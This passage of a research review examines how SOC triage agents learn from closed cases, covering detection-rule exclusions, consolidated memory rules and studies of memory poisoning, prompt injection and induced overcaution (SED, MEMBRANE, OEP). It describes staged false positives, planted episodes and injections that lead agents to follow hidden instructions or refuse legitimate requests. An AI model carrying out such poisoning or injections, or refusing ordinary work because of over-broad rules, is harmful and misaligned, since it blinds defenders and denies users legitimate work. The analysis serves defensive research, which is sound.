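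An attacker may get past a language model more easily than a geometric boundary. The same twenty cases support the conclusion that the login is normal, but the model could go further and infer that the user is trustworthy, which they don't show. The attack would then no longer need to resemble the harmless activity. None of these studies measured how often security agents make this mistake.

### Letting history change the order of the queue

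One defence is to let an account's history lower an alert's priority but never close an alert about behaviour that is new for that account. A record of harmless VPN logins could lower the priority of an alert about another VPN login, or even let the agent close it if the login matched the earlier ones. The record would not affect alerts about the account's first export of the customer database, first use of an administrator's tool or first upload to an unknown address. The agent would have to investigate those using fresh evidence, as it would for an account with no history.

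This keeps much of the benefit of memory, since most repeated alerts really are repeats. It also deals with the stolen account, because a thief usually wants to do something the owner never did.

Deciding what counts as new is difficult. People change projects and start using new systems, so a strict definition would bring back many of the alerts that memory was supposed to remove. Under a loose definition, an attacker could export ten customer records in March, 100 in April and the whole table in May, so that the full export would not look new. A fixed limit on export size would stop this, but a comparison with the previous month would not.

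Someone also has to review the low-priority alerts eventually. In a queue as overloaded as the supercomputing centre's, an alert at the bottom is effectively closed. A team could set a maximum waiting time or review a random sample of the low-priority alerts. Sampling 2% would give a 64% chance of picking up at least one of 50 alerts from a staged record, but only a 2% chance of picking up the single alert from the attack itself, so the rule about new behaviour would still have to catch that alert.

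## Do exclusions and suppression rules learned from closed cases leave lasting gaps?

An agent that consults an account's history still investigates the next alert, so new evidence can lead it to a different verdict. Teams add exclusions for the same reason they give agents memory, but an exclusion stops the alert from firing.

### From a closed case to an exclusion

Someone who turns a closed case into an exclusion has to choose which log fields describe the harmless event, decide how broadly each field should match, and deploy the changed rule.

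The documentation for Security Onion, a free monitoring platform, describes a company whose nightly vulnerability scan connects to a decoy server and raises an alert each time. An analyst adds a filter on the scanner's address, and by default the filter takes effect as soon as they save it. The address ends in "/32", which limits the match to one machine. With "/24", the filter would cover 256 neighbouring addresses, and an intruder who took over any of those machines could probe the decoy without raising this alert.

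The attacker who posed as an approved scanner would gain more from such a filter than from a false note in the agent's memory, because the rule would not fire in May.

Often one person closes a case and another edits the rule. On Elastic's site, Jewitt describes a switch labelled "Open tuning request?" that teams can add to each case, with a text field for the details. The rule's editor may then rely on the analyst's summary without looking at the original logs.

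Where the condition is applied also matters. An exclusion inside a rule hides an event from that rule only. According to Pukaliak's *Filters*, SOC Prime, which supplies detection rules, offers filters that run before rule matching, so the rules never check an event that fits the filter. If a product keeps the alerts that a suppression rule hides, someone can still count them later.

### One exclusion, written several ways

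Sigma is an open format for detection rules, and software can convert its rules for use in most commercial log-search products. Volunteers and companies maintain a large public collection of them. This shortened Sigma rule alerts when a program loads a Windows library used to manage shadow copies, the snapshots from which Windows can restore files:

```yaml
selection:
  ImageLoaded|endswith: '\vss_ps.dll'
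filter_backup:
  Image|endswith: '\backupagent.exe'
condition: selection and not filter_backup
```

Ransomware often deletes shadow copies before encrypting a disk, but backup software uses them every night. The rule's first block describes the suspicious event, and the second describes the harmless program that caused the false alarms, here an invented backup tool. The last line makes the rule fire when an event matches the first block but not the second.

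The field `Image` contains the full path of the program that loaded the library, but the exclusion checks only how the path ends. Any program called backupagent.exe fits, wherever it sits on the disk. The analyst could have identified the same tool in stricter ways:

| What the exclusion checks | What an attacker needs to satisfy it | What the defender has to put up with |
|---|---|---|
| File name only | A program with that name in any folder | Almost nothing, since the name rarely changes |
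| Full path in a protected folder, such as Program Files | Permission to write to that folder, normally an administrator's | The exclusion fails if the tool moves |
| Valid signature from the tool's publisher | The publisher's signing key, or a way to misuse a genuine program | The logs must record the signature |
| File hash | The identical file | The exclusion fails at every update |

The looser versions are also the easiest to maintain, so a busy analyst has a reason to choose them. A signature isn't always available either. For this kind of event, Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool that many Sigma rules rely on, records signature details for the library but not for the program that loaded it. A signature also proves only who published a program. For example, the certutil.exe that intruders use to fetch files is a genuine, signed Windows tool.

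The attacker may also have chosen the value that the exclusion matches. Suppose an intruder with an ordinary user's account runs a harmless program under the backup tool's name, and it trips this rule. An analyst recognises the name, closes the case and excludes that name. The intruder can later run something harmful under the same name. To exclude the full path instead, the analyst would have had to enter an odd location, such as the user's download folder, and might have noticed that it was wrong.

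### Software that proposes the change

Some vendors now automate the step from closed case to changed rule. According to Panther's product page, *Detection Engine*, when an analyst closes an alert as a false positive, the company's software finds the rule that raised it and checks whether the rule could be more precise. If so, it proposes a pull request, a suggested code change that a colleague must approve. The request shows the old and new versions of the rule side by side, with an explanation and test results. Panther promises that nothing goes live without human approval.

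SiliconANGLE's *Panther rolls out AI SOC Platform with agents that learn and improve* (2026), a report on the product's March launch, describes a wider loop in which every triage outcome becomes a label for tuning detection rules. It also describes a triage agent that resolves harmless alerts by itself. Neither account specifies whether the agent's own closures count as outcomes. If they do, a wrong verdict could lead to a proposed exclusion, and the code review would be the first human check.

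Panther credits the loop with an 85% cut in false positives at Docker, but gives no method and no figure for missed attacks. Readers need both to judge the result, because a rule that excluded everything would also eliminate false positives. Panther also reports no test in which someone staged false positives to get an exclusion.

Teams can build something similar themselves. In *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow*, a published runbook, an AI agent reads analysts' feedback in closed cases, edits the matching rule and opens a pull request. A pipeline then deploys the change.

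In their May 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues found that research had only partly worked out this loop and that commercial versions keep their tuning logic secret. They see no formal, auditable interface that turns triage results into rule changes while guarding against a gradual build-up of suppression and attacker-controlled blind spots, and they list building one among their nine research priorities. Panther's pull requests meet part of this need by recording what changed and who approved it, but that record doesn't show whether the harmless event was genuine or who chose the values in the exclusion.

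### Nine years of exclusions in a public collection

Companies rarely publish their detection rules, so the best evidence about what happens to exclusions comes from public collections, where every past version is available. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) tracks 6,859 rules from Sigma and a collection run by Splunk, a maker of log-search software. About 56% of the rules changed their detection logic at least once, and between a quarter and a third alternated between edits to catch more and edits to reduce false alarms. One Splunk rule, aimed at intruders who use PowerShell to move between machines, went unchanged for ten quarters before someone excluded Microsoft's software-deployment agent.

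Long and Evans also measured how quickly maintainers reversed changes. The median in Sigma was 114.5 hours, but that figure leaves out exclusions that nobody ever removed, so it doesn't show that mistakes are usually fixed quickly.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, measured those cases. They took Long and Evans's Sigma data, which contains 8,234 revisions to the logic of 2,355 rules between December 2016 and April 2026, and looked for every revision that added an exclusion. Maintainers don't label such changes, so the researchers had to infer them from the text. For each version of a rule they counted three things:

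- $E_p$, the number of separate conditions that stop the rule from firing
- $E_v$, the number of values listed in those conditions
- $S_p$, the number of conditions that describe what the rule looks for, leaving out any that match everything

With $\Delta$ for the change from one version to the next, a revision counts as an added exclusion when

$$\big(\Delta E_p > 0 \ \text{ or } \ (\Delta E_p = 0 \text{ and } \Delta E_v > 0)\big) \ \text{ and } \ \Delta S_p \le 0$$

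Counting the values in a rule reveals changes that a comparison of its structure would not show. For example, one rule detects programs that read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login secrets, but ignores a list of approved programs. In 2021 a maintainer added a fourth program to that list without changing the number of conditions in the rule. Of the exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found, 31% took this form.

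The last part of the test covers revisions that make a rule detect something new and add a condition to stop the new part from misfiring. These widen the rule, so they shouldn't count as narrowing it. The test counts a revision as a withdrawal when it shrinks the exclusions without making the rule detect anything more.

### How far to trust the detection method

To check the test, one author labelled 120 revisions by hand, seeing only the changed conditions and not the maintainers' notes. The author could reach a decision on 58 of the revisions that the test had flagged and agreed with the test on 48 of them, a precision of 83%. The test finds an estimated 91% of all added exclusions (its recall).

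The recall figure is uncertain because the hand check covered few of the revisions where the test could have missed an added exclusion. The test found no change in the exclusions in 5,861 of the 8,234 revisions, and the hand check reached a decision on only 13 of these. All 13 decisions agreed with the test. But if the test had missed an added exclusion in 5% of those 5,861 revisions, a sample of 13 would still show no misses about half the time, and recall would be about 76%. Maintainers would then have added more exclusions than the study reports.

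Only one rater did the labelling, and that rater couldn't decide on 27 of the 120 revisions and discussed 15 of them with an AI assistant. The labels only distinguished added exclusions from everything else, so nobody checked by hand how many of the apparent withdrawals were real.

The maintainers' notes provide a separate check because the test never used them. Among the added exclusions that the researchers could match to a single note, 30.9% of the notes used words such as "false positive" or "noisy", compared with 3.0% of the notes for revisions that neither added nor withdrew exclusions. Many notes are too short to give a reason, so false alarms may also have prompted many of the remaining 69%.

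### Maintainers add far more than they remove

Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. More than three-quarters of the revised rules never gained any exclusions, but the average number of added exclusions per rule still grew from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026.

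To find out how long exclusions last, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran had to deal with the fact that one added last year can't show whether it will survive for three. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive when a study ends:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $\hat{S}(t)$ is the estimated share of exclusions still in force at age $t$. At each age $t_i$ when someone removed at least one exclusion, $d_i$ is the number removed and $n_i$ is the number that had lasted that long and were still under observation. An exclusion still in force counts in $n_i$ only up to its current age and does not count as removed.

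The researchers could measure a duration for 1,584 exclusions, and maintainers later removed 203 of them. The researchers estimate that 93.3% of exclusions last at least six months, 89.9% at least a year and 86.7% at least three years. An exclusion that lasts a year therefore has less than a 4% chance of being removed in the next two years.

Even some of those removals only changed how the exclusion was written. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced the history of the actual shadow-copy rule, which gained 27 exclusions. Twenty-four are still in force. Maintainers replaced the other three with near-identical versions, for instance by putting a backslash in front of a file name, so nobody had reconsidered any of them.

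In October 2022 a maintainer added a temporary exclusion to the same rule, covering everything in the two Program Files folders, where most Windows software is installed. The maintainer left a comment asking users to replace the folder name with the specific programs they run. The exclusion was still there three and a half years later, and any company that copied the rule without reading the comment got the whole exclusion.

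Maintainers don't seem to remove exclusions any sooner when the affected rule is the only one covering an attack technique. The researchers matched rules to techniques using the rules' labels from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Of the 71 exclusions on rules that were the only ones covering their technique, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules with some backup. A statistical test found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.49), but the smaller group had only eight removals, so the test could easily have missed a difference in removal speed of less than about twofold.

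### Which exclusions an attacker could use

An exclusion helps an attacker only if they can match it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 5,336 file paths and names in the added exclusions and judged how hard each would be to match. A program with no special permissions could match 64.1% of them by using the right file name or an ordinary user's folder. Another 33.0% required permission to write to a protected folder.

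They also sorted the values by breadth, since some name a single file and others cover a whole folder tree. About 5% of the values don't fit the resulting grid.

| | Names one file | Covers a folder tree or broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary program can satisfy it | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Needs write access to a protected folder | 18.4% | 13.3% |

The researchers suggest starting a review with the 657 values (12.3%) that are both broad and easy to satisfy, and leaving alone the 18.4% that are narrow and protected. This order is practical for a team that can't review thousands of exclusions, and software can work it out from the rule's text.

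The ranking treats each value separately, although an exclusion may require several conditions to hold together. For example, some of the file names in the shadow-copy rule count only if the program is also in the Windows folder, which a program without special permissions normally can't write to. The 64.1% is therefore probably too high, though it's unclear by how much.

The ranking also treats administrator rights as an obstacle, but some rules look for actions that attackers take only after obtaining those rights. Deleting shadow copies requires administrator rights, so ransomware that is ready to do it can also write to Program Files. For a rule like this, an exclusion in the 18.4% group may offer little protection. A better ranking would compare the rights needed to satisfy the exclusion with those needed for the attack.

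An attacker can also get past a rule without using its exclusions. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) tried to evade 292 Sigma rules for newly started Windows programs. They fully evaded 110 and partly evaded another 19, for example by reordering a command's options or using the long form of an option where the rule expected the short one. Planting an exclusion is therefore more useful against a rule that is hard to evade, such as one that fires on any program loading a particular library.

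Uetz and colleagues worked out the evasions by hand on a Windows 10 test system, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran overstate this result when they cite it as evidence from a live enterprise network. Uetz and colleagues used four weeks of events from the live network, which had more than 50,000 users, to test AMIDES, their system for catching evasions. AMIDES compares each event with the rules and a record of ordinary activity, and it caught 70% of the evasions without a false alarm. It might do less well against a planted exclusion, because a team that believes some activity is harmless will probably leave it in the record of ordinary activity.

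### Why nobody goes back to check

Analysts usually review a rule because it has fired. An exclusion stops the rule from firing on one kind of event, which also removes the alerts that would have led someone to question the exclusion. The rule still raises other alerts, so it appears to work normally. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose that this is why exclusions last so long.

About half of the removals came within six months and three-quarters within a year, when the person who added the exclusion might still remember it. This could mean that bad exclusions stay in place once people forget them. But most exclusions may instead be correct, with maintainers fixing the few bad ones quickly and having no reason to touch the rest. The data is equally consistent with both explanations, and the researchers can't tell which is right because the rule text doesn't show whether the excluded software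 was harmless where the rule was running.

A false memory in an agent leaves more evidence than an exclusion does. The agent still receives the alert and records a disposition, so a reviewer could later find a case that it closed for a bad reason. After an exclusion takes effect, the only trace is an ordinary log entry among billions, which is lost when the company deletes its old logs. To preserve the evidence, a team could run a second copy of the rule without the exclusion and save the matches without alerting anyone. The matches would show how much the exclusion hides and whether that has changed. This takes computing time and some attention, so it would best suit broad exclusions that are easy to satisfy.

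The study doesn't show how often attackers benefit from exclusions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observed no attackers and found no evidence that anyone had planted an exclusion. The study covers exclusions that people wrote for a public collection, not the private exclusions and suppression rules inside companies, which may accumulate faster or slower. It also leaves out the standalone filters that Sigma introduced in August 2024, which apply one exclusion to many rules.

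### If an agent writes the exclusions

An agent that drafts exclusions would reduce the work each one takes. A person will often tolerate an alert several times before spending half an hour writing a rule, but an agent could propose one after the first closed case. An attacker who wanted an exclusion would then need to stage one harmless event instead of ten.

More proposals would also mean more exclusions in force. A team that adds five a month would add 180 in three years, and about 160 would still be in force if they last as long as Sigma's. An agent that adds 50 a month would leave about 1,600. If 1% of them rested on staged evidence, that would be 16 gaps instead of one or two. This assumes the team reviews and removes exclusions no faster than before, although removal could speed up too.

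Human approval limits the damage only if the reviewer can spot a bad proposal. Reviewing 50 proposals a month at ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours, which a team could manage. But in a workflow like Panther's, the reviewer relies largely on material that comes with the proposal, such as an explanation and test results. Those tests might confirm that the rule ignores the backup tool and still fires on a known attack, but they wouldn't necessarily check whether it fires when the attack uses the backup tool's name.

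Software could also make the reviewer's job easier. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that each proposal should show how broad the exclusion is, how easily an attacker could satisfy it, and whether the rule is the only one covering its technique. They also suggest giving each exclusion an expiry or review date. An agent could also search past logs for everything the exclusion would have hidden, and replace a file name with the full path whenever the logs contain one. People sometimes make the same replacement, as in one Sigma revision where a maintainer replaced five exclusions based on file names, including chrome.exe and firefox.exe, with three based on full paths.

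An agent could also propose removing exclusions, a task that no one in the Sigma project seems to be responsible for. It would have to be set up to do this, because an agent that a vendor judges by the number of false positives it eliminates will score worse each time it restores an alert. The agent also couldn't find candidates for removal in closed cases, since an excluded event never becomes a case.

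## What happens when case memories are condensed into general rules?

Past closures can also become standing permissions in an agent's memory, without anyone editing a detection rule. This happens through consolidation, which condenses many case memories into a general rule that the agent applies to new alerts without going back to the cases. The rule takes up less of the model's prompt than the cases would and covers alerts that don't closely resemble any old case, but it may leave out the conditions that made the old verdicts correct.

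### Three closures become one sentence

Suppose a backup server triggers an alert for a large encrypted upload on three nights in March. Each time, an analyst finds the job in the backup schedule, confirms that the data went to the company's storage provider, and closes the alert as a benign positive. The agent then condenses the three cases into the rule "backup traffic at night is harmless".

| What all three cases had in common | What the rule kept | What the rule now also covers |
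|---|---|---|
| One server, which runs the backups | Nothing | Uploads from any machine |
| The storage provider's address | Nothing | Uploads to an address the attacker rents |
| The backup service's account | Nothing | Uploads by a stolen account |
| About 200 GB, between 1 and 3 a.m. | "At night" | Any amount, at any hour of the night |
| An analyst found the job in the schedule | "Backup" | Anything that looks like a backup |

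The change in the last row is the most harmful. In the cases, the analyst checked the schedule before concluding that something was a backup, but the rule leaves the agent to decide what counts as one. An intruder might satisfy the rule by naming a program after the backup tool.

The rule has to drop some conditions, or it would fit only those three nights. But the cases can't show which conditions matter, because every condition held every time. A fourth case, in which a thief copied a file server to an unknown address at 2 a.m., would show that the hour proves little. Real attacks are rare, so few teams have such a case, and the software that condenses closures mostly processes examples without an attack.

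### A product that writes its own rules

Intezer, a company that sells a security agent, released a memory system called Org Brain in July 2026. *Loop engineering comes to the SOC* (Tevet, 2026) describes its two parts. "Muscle memory" holds the security team's ways of working, such as which query to run after a suspicious login and which detections to close immediately because they have been benign 400 times in a row. "Self-awareness" holds facts about machines, users and the layout of the organization's logs. Tevet, Intezer's chief executive, says Org Brain can import years of closed cases before it processes its first alert.

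After each investigation, a "superior model" reviews what the agent found, what analysts corrected and which path led to the verdict, and Intezer's Org Brain stores the conclusions. A second model writes them, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Intezer Launches Org Brain to Add Self-Learning Organizational Memory*.

In MSSP Alert's *Intezer’s Org Brain brings continuous learning to the SOC*, Tevet warns that "bad data compounds fast" in an agent that learns continuously. He says Org Brain compares each new conclusion with everything else it holds, looks for contradictions and flags weakly supported conclusions. Analysts can also inspect what it has learned and overrule it.

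These checks should stop a single odd verdict from becoming a rule. They would help less in the backup example, because the three closures agree and the rule contradicts none of them. A run of 400 benign closures would look like stronger evidence than three, even if an attacker had staged most of them. The human override works only if somebody notices the bad rule. Intezer says that fewer than 2% of the alerts on its platform need human review and estimates that Org Brain could lower this to about 1%, which would give people fewer chances to notice a bad rule.

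Intezer hasn't published figures on accuracy or missed threats, and told MSSP Alert that it needs more customer data first. So there is no public evidence of how often the reviewer model catches rules that are too broad.

### How one wrong verdict becomes five

As with Elastic's one-click closures, an agent that stores its own verdicts may copy a wrong one when it looks up a past case, leaving two wrong verdicts in memory instead of one.

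A simple illustration shows how far this can go. Let $e$ be the fresh error rate, meaning the share of alerts that the agent gets wrong without any help from memory, and $a$ the share of past errors that it copies when it retrieves them. If a share $p$ of the stored verdicts is wrong, the next batch will have an error rate of about $e + ap$. The rate stops rising when the new batch is as bad as the memory it came from:

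$$p = e + a\,p \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = \frac{e}{1-a}$$

With made-up values of 2% for $e$ and 0.8 for $a$, the error rate settles at 10%. Each new error leads to 0.8 copies on average, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on, for five errors in total, including the original. The rate would settle at 4% if the agent copied half of past errors, and at 40% if it copied 95% of them.

The formula assumes that each alert draws on one past case and that nobody corrects errors. If an agent read several cases, the correct ones might outweigh a bad one. Reviewing verdicts before storage would help a lot. If a reviewer removed half of the wrong ones, the agent's error rate would settle at 3.3%. A reviewer that shared the agent's blind spots and removed only one in ten would leave it at 7.1%.

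Condensing the cases probably raises $a$ for the alerts the rule covers. An agent that has only the sentence about backup traffic can't compare a new upload with the three old cases and notice that the server is different.

### Evidence that agents copy their own mistakes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this copying in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, an effect they called experience-following. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one predicts a car's path, and one identifies the type of attack from the features of network traffic. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records, and the researchers varied what it stored after each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks each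 agent got right.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The first two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing. To check whether stored mistakes were the cause, the researchers repeated the driving test with the answers in the retrieved records replaced by correct ones. The agent that stored everything fell further behind this error-free version as the run went on, which is consistent with errors accumulating.

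The third agent does the work closest to a SOC's, and it got only three fewer of its 1,200 test cases right when it stored everything. Copied errors seem to have had little effect on it. It labels traffic but doesn't investigate, so it is only a rough proxy for a security agent.

The language-model reviewer nearly doubled accuracy on health records but left the driving agent worse off than if it had stored nothing. When the reviewer also chose which old records to delete for poor results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The same kind of deletion raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the correct answers were used to judge results. A reviewer model that judges badly can therefore make a memory worse, which matters for products like Org Brain, although a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini might judge better.

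Xiong and colleagues' agents stored whole cases. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared storing cases with storing rules condensed from them. They tested general-purpose agents on simulated household chores, online shopping and science tasks. Averaged over nine combinations of task and model, the success rate was 53.5% for agents that kept only cases, 49.0% for those that kept only rules, and 49.3% for those that kept both. The best design, at 59.9%, kept the cases, wrote guidance for the current task when that seemed useful, and then discarded it.

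A narrower comparison changed only whether the agent stored or discarded its guidance. In all four settings, the agent did better when it discarded the guidance, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. Even when GPT-5.5 selected the good rules and only those were added to the discarding agent's memory, its success on shopping tasks fell from 56% to 44%.

The paper also describes how a deleted rule could return, which it calls error reproduction. Suppose the backup rule leads the agent to close an alert about an upload from a file server. Someone later deletes the rule, but the closure stays in case memory, and the next round of condensing may derive the same rule from it. The evidence for this loop is only an association. In most of the six settings that the researchers logged, rules descended from harmful-looking rules were more likely to look harmful, but the researchers give no group sizes and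 say that the pattern doesn't prove cause.

### A defence that learned too much from one attack

None of those tests involved an attacker. Noor and Jiang showed that an attacker can deliberately provoke an over-broad rule. In their experiment, SED, the defence that writes security rules from harmful episodes, learned to refuse ordinary membership requests.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SED cut the success rate of prompt injections to 0.42% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for general-purpose agents, compared with 3.7% for the best rival defence. In the released test, AgentDojo's checker determined which episodes were harmful enough to learn from. No company has such a checker for real work, so Noor and Jiang used SED's judge, a language model, instead.

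The planted instruction had the agent add an outsider to a private channel, so the right lesson would have been to ignore membership changes that come from untrusted content. SED's over-broad rule dropped the condition about where the request came from, much as the backup rule dropped the server and the destination.

With that one planted episode in memory, an agent running on a Nemotron model completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests, compared with all 50 without it. The comparison runs also had a SED memory, which had already learned from one ordinary injection, so the drop comes from the planted episode rather than from having learned rules at all. Further planted episodes didn't broaden the rule. The rule stayed in memory during later harmless use, but its effect weakened.

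SED still blocked the original injection, which an agent without learned rules had followed six times out of six. A rule against adding anyone also stops the attacker from being added. The study therefore shows a defence becoming too strict, but gives no evidence that poisoning can make SED miss attacks.

The attack requires a model that obeys hidden instructions, and a separate test measured which models do. Nemotron followed an injected request to add a Slack user in seven of eight trials and one to add a bank payee in all eight. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed them in seven and six trials, respectively. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never followed either request. Noor and Jiang also list DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as resistant, but they report figures for it only on the banking task, where it followed the request in none of 16 trials. Injections written by a trained attacker model might work better against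 the last three models.

The five more direct attacks on SED's learning failed at different points:

- Instructions planted for SED to store never reached the memory, because the model that writes the rules summarised the episode and didn't copy its text.
- Extra memories failed to push a useful rule out of reach, because SED retrieves rules by relevance.
- Related rules, planted so that SED would merge them into an unsafe one, left the defence as strong as before or stronger.
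- Forged evidence, such as fake audit logs claiming that a harmful action had succeeded, fooled the judge in none of ten cases.
- Splitting a harmful action into innocent-looking steps failed in all three cases, because the judge recognised the combined effect.

These samples are small. A forgery that worked a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one experiment in 18. The forgery result also may not carry over to triage. SED's judge can check a claim against its own agent's actions, but a security agent has to infer someone else's actions from logs that the attacker may have influenced.

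When nobody was attacking, the judge marked some harmless episodes as harmful, including a summary of a restricted channel for someone authorised to read it and a legitimate update to a data field.

### Other memories that err towards caution

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory designed to prevent this kind of over-reaction. It serves a guard that protects general-purpose models and agents from jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Each entry pairs the conditions for blocking a request with a similar harmless request that the guard must allow. When the researchers removed the paired learning, the guard's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on one benchmark and from 6.3% to 26.2% on another.

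They also tried to poison it. When the attacker worked through the normal learning process and supplied poison at a rate of 20%, attempts to get harmful requests accepted raised the share let through only from 2.1% to 2.5%. Attempts to make the guard refuse harmless requests raised refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. Noor and Jiang quote these results side by side, but the results come from separate experiments. In the first, refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 5.0% to 9.2%, even though the poison was meant to make the guard more permissive.

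An attacker who could write directly into the memory did more harm, raising refusals to 32.1%. Choi and colleagues then made the system rank entries by provenance, the record of where an entry came from, who approved it and when. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the usual weight brought refusals back down to 10.8%. They didn't test an attacker who knows the guard's prompt and targets the half of each entry that describes what to allow. That half would matter most in a triage memory, because a rule for dismissing alerts consists mainly of permissions.

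In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) made agents excessively cautious using cases that contain no mistake. The attacker, who needs only an ordinary user's access, gives the agent an unusual problem and an odd method that solves it, then adds a plausible warning that the normal method would lead to disaster. When the agent reflects on its recent cases, it may turn the odd method into a rule for all similar problems. A filter that checks facts would have little reason to reject these cases.

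The researchers tested agents for maths, medical questions and tool use. With GPT-4o, maths accuracy fell from 91% to 40% and medical accuracy from 87% to 43%. The tool-using agent still got 87% of its tasks right, but its average steps per task rose from 1.18 to 2.87 because it kept making redundant calls. Most of the attack's effect came from the warning. In maths, the attack succeeded 59% of the time with the warning and 15% of the time with only the problem and its solution. Using a language model to screen the inputs and memories for harm and errors reduced the attack's success rate to 40%, compared with 15% or less for four older attacks.

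The attack had little effect when the agent reflected on a batch of mostly ordinary cases, and worked best when every case in the batch came from the attacker. This is worrying for rules about a single machine or domain, since an attacker may be able to supply every case. The researchers recommend that agents look for a wider range of examples before they turn a case into a rule.

OEP's rules made agents too careful, but the same method might make a security agent too lenient if the warning were about a protective action. For example, a case might record that isolating a database server during a backup would have destroyed a month of orders. An agent could turn this into a rule against isolating database servers, which would help an intruder who had compromised one. Wang and colleagues didn't test security agents, so this is speculation.

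### Putting the missing conditions back

Noor and Jiang tested two ways to stop SED from writing over-broad rules. The first, an idea from Membrane, is to show SED a matched harmless episode when it writes a rule about a harmful one, as an example of what the rule must still allow. Someone has to choose that example by hand.

The second is an automatic broadness check, which runs after SED drafts a rule and before it saves it:

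1. A language model invents eight legitimate requests of the same kind as the blocked action, such as adding one colleague, adding several or inviting an outsider, using new names and channels.
2. The check marks the rule as too broad if it forbids adding, inviting or granting access without any condition on who made the request. It also marks the rule if a model predicts that it would block the invented requests.
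3. SED rewrites a broad rule to add the missing condition, with at most two attempts.
4. The check accepts the new version if it still detects the original attack and is no longer too broad. If neither attempt passes, SED keeps the narrowest version that still detects the attack.

The table gives the share of legitimate requests that the agents completed after poisoning. The Nemotron figures come from Noor and Jiang's second batch of runs.

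| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| With a paired harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the broadness check | 88% | 60% |

Neither repair let the original injection through in 60 attempts. Neither restored Nemotron to the 100% success rate it had before poisoning, and which repair works better depends on the model. The difference between the two on Nemotron is small enough to be chance. For gpt-oss-120b, the researchers counted only the two tasks that the model solved reliably without poisoning. Ten runs of two tasks would give only multiples of 5%, but its column has 44% and 72%, so the number of trials behind those figures is unclear.

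Nemotron added several people at once in eight of ten runs with the broadness check and in three of ten with the paired example, probably because one example can't represent every legitimate variation. Of the 25 rules that SED proposed in these runs, 15 already had the right condition, the check narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad. Even with a correct rule, the agent still refused some requests that looked like the attack because it applied the rule too cautiously.

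A triage memory would need the same check in reverse. Before storing the rule "backup traffic at night is harmless", the software would invent examples of data theft that resemble a backup, such as an upload from a file server to an unknown address at 2 a.m., and test whether the rule would dismiss them. The rule would fail until it specified the server and destination and required a check against the backup schedule. The examples would have to be varied enough to expose each missing condition, and an intruder who had taken over the backup server might still meet most of those conditions. Noor and Jiang tested only rules that forbid things, so it is unknown how well the reversed check would work.

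## Does bad feedback survive in a model trained on a customer's own cases?

A condensed rule such as "backup traffic at night is harmless" is at least a sentence that someone can find and delete. If a vendor trains a model on the same closures, the belief ends up in the model's weights, where nobody can look it up. Training shows the model one labelled alert after another, or a small batch at a time, and after each one shifts the weights to make the recorded verdict more likely:

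$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell(\theta_k;\, x_k, y_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the model's weights after $k$ steps, $x_k$ is the alert and $y_k$ is the analyst's verdict. The function $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts that verdict, $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step can change every weight that training adjusts, so no weight is specific to one verdict. Subtracting the step that a false label caused would not be enough to remove the label's effect, because all the later steps started from the weights it produced.

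### How a closed case becomes training data

An alert and its disposition already form a question with an answer, and a model can learn to predict one from the other. If an analyst only approves or rejects what the agent wrote, a method called KTO uses these votes to make approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. If the analyst overturns the agent's verdict, there are two competing answers to the same alert, which make a preference pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs with this error measure:

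$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The analyst's answer is $y_w$ and the agent's is $y_l$. For each answer, the ratio $r$ compares the probability that the model now gives it, $\pi_\theta$, with the probability before this training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two answers' ratios into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it reacts. The error falls as the analyst's answer becomes more probable relative to the agent's, whether or not the analyst was right.

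### Who trains on analysts' verdicts

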